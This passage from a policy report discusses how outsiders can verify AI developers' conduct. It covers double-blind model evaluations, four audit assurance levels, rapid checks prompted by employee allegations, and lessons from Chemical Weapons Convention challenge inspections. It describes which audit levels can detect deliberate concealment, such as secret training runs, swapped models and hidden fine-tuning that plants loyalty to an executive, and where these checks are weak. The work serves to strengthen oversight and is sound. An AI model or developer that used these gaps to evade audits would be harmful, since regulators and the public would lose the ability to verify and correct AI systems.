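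In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets on both sides, in Isaac, Messing and Lum's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on one H100 chip in Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested it with prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, taken from a reserve set that was owned by the benchmark organisation MLCommons and that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators never saw the weights and that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses.

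The trial's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), gives no scores, so it shows that the arrangement can work but not how the model performed. The design lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out. In practice, Gemini depended on proprietary functions that the engineers could not replace within the project. AVERI knew this and accepted that only Google could inspect some of the code.

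Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and whoever hosts the sealed machine can switch it off. These weaknesses are tolerable when both sides want an honest benchmark score. If someone made an allegation against Google's leadership, another company would have to host the machine, and a different party would have to verify its attestation.

In both trials, the human work took longer than the computation, and Trask and colleagues name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. This is a reason to agree on the question and the search code beforehand, since 24 hours is far too short to negotiate either. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

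The same approach works for training data. In a demonstration by EleutherAI, a research group, an outsider wrote a query to search for dangerous biological knowledge and tested it on mock data. The developer reviewed the query, and the outsider then received the results from the private data. A verifier could use a similar query to count fine-tuning conversations that praise the chief executive, but only if the developer gave up its right to reject the query.

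### Four levels of assurance

A rapid check addresses one question about one set of records. An audit of the whole company must establish much more, including whether the records can be trusted. Brundage and colleagues divide such audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Time | Access | What it can detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Programming interface to several model versions, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Glaring problems | Achievable; early pilots done |
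| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of training logs and data; computing records; staff interviews | Negligence, and gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting secrets and standardising methods |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; compute accounting; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undeclared training runs | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 |
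| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware inspection; unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden jobs and secret systems without safeguards | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels depended on significant investment beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 at least very difficult at the time of writing, and AAL-4 infeasible. The missing pieces include effective compute accounting and log software that has been mathematically proved correct. AAL-4 would also involve destroying sample chips to check for tampering.

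An AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, according to one very uncertain estimate. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is still small for a company that spends $100 million on a single training run.

The levels match the five test allegations fairly closely. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the model under examination is the one in service, which is relevant to the swapped-model allegation. Checking the secret-run allegation requires AAL-3. Only AAL-4 covers small hidden fine-tuning jobs and unrestricted private systems, which are the subjects of the planted-loyalty and internal-misuse allegations. At the two lower levels, auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, but the employee alleges that it is.

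An employee's tip can partly make up for this, as it does in replay, because an AAL-2 auditor could thoroughly examine the day the employee named. An auditor who already had clearance and knew the company's systems could also start a rapid check without the usual preparations.

### False and malicious allegations

One objection to rapid checks is that people would abuse them. A rival could pay a company's employee to make allegations that expose its secrets, and an opponent of AI could file an allegation every week to stop the company from working.

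The three-way answer limits what a dishonest complainant can learn, because one answer out of three carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information. That is very little if the question is about an executive's conduct. But a complainant who could ask anything could use twelve yes-or-no answers to narrow the size of the company's next model to one of $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ ranges, so the regulator should accept only questions from the agreed list.

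The examiners see much more than the answer, so they pose the more serious risk of a leak. Companies already take this kind of risk in mergers. Brundage and colleagues note that "clean teams" in mergers read confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Examiners could accept similar restrictions, including a ban on working for competitors for some years.

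A check wouldn't halt work either, because the examiners read the custodian's copies rather than the company's servers. The main burden would fall on a few lawyers and security staff. Quotas on complaints could limit that burden, but a guilty executive's friends could use up a per-company quota with harmless complaints. It would be safer to limit how often one person can complain and let the duty officer combine overlapping allegations.

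Penalties are harder to get right, but the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* offers a model. The convention's governing council has 12 hours to vote, by a three-quarters majority, to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive. After an inspection, the council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost.

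Few employees could pay such a bill, and the threat of one would silence honest people who had seen only part of what happened. The penalty should therefore apply only to someone who knew the allegation was false. A "no" alone wouldn't prove that, since the log might be incomplete.

### The inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows what can happen to a right that is difficult to use. Any member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The inspected state may get only 12 hours' notice and has no right to refuse, though it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, for example by removing sensitive papers and equipment.

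The treaty took effect in 1997. By July 2025 no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the treaty. States had reason to be suspicious. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, notes that OPCW investigations found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

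Several of the reasons appear in Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020), which argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing three Syrian sites. The requesting state has to disclose the information behind its suspicion. The accused state may demand an inspection in return, or block the inspectors illegally, which would damage the procedure. The accused state can also bargain over the boundary of the site. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach its proposed boundary, that boundary becomes final.

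OPCW (2025) reminded member states in October 2025 that only they can start an investigation, so the organisation's own staff cannot act on a suspicion. States have preferred to ask for specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

The right to a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations without being used, but it evidently didn't deter Syria. Some practical arrangements are also incomplete. In May 2025, 51 member states had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged states to set a precedent for challenge inspections.

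By contrast, Greengarden counts 6,600 routine inspections between April 1997 and October 2017. These inspections cover sites that states have already declared, and they don't involve an accusation.

A regulator could make rapid checks routine by running perhaps one a month on each large developer, at random times and with randomly chosen names and dates. It would run any check prompted by an employee the same way, so the company would have no reason to think that someone had complained, at least until the lawyer saw the sessions in question. The regulator could act on an employee's word without waiting for a government to make an accusation. Regular checks would also reveal lost key shares and unreadable copies while there was still time to replace them.
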